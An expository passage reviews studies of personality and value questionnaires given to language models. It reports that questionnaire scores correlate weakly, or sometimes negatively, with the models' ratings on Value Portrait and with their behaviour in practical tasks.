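Choi and colleagues compared questionnaires with Value Portrait, a test closer to how people use these models. It has 520 ready-made replies to 104 real requests for advice or help, such as a question about wedding etiquette when the groom's father is dying. The model rates how similar each reply is to its own thoughts. They gave ten models both kinds of test, using three prompts and the scale in both directions.

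The rank correlation between a model's five trait scores on the BFI and on Value Portrait ranged from −0.20 to 0.90 across models, with an average of 0.26. The average was higher, at 0.61, for a questionnaire about ten values, largely because most models put benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare near the top both times. A rank correlation based on only five traits is very imprecise, but the models' BFI profiles clearly did not carry over well to Value Portrait.

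Value Portrait may not be the more accurate of the two. A reply counts towards a trait if 46 people's ratings of it correlated above 0.3 with their own scores on that trait. With 520 replies and five traits, chance alone would produce about 56 correlations of that size, and 227 replies qualified for at least one trait. The models also didn't write the replies, so the comparison is still between two kinds of self-report. Persona prompts produced exaggerated profiles on the questionnaires but not on Value Portrait, so questionnaire scores may be a poor measure of how far a persona has changed a model.

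Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in practical tasks. The tests were moderately reliable when the items and prompts varied, but the scores did not match behaviour, and some of the correlations were negative. Contreras found a similar mismatch for traits designed around language models, where the models' self-descriptions hardly predicted how people rated their replies.

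Moderate reliability combined with a negative correlation can mislead anyone choosing a model. The scores are repeatable enough to look trustworthy, but the model with the least racist questionnaire answers could behave worse in the task.
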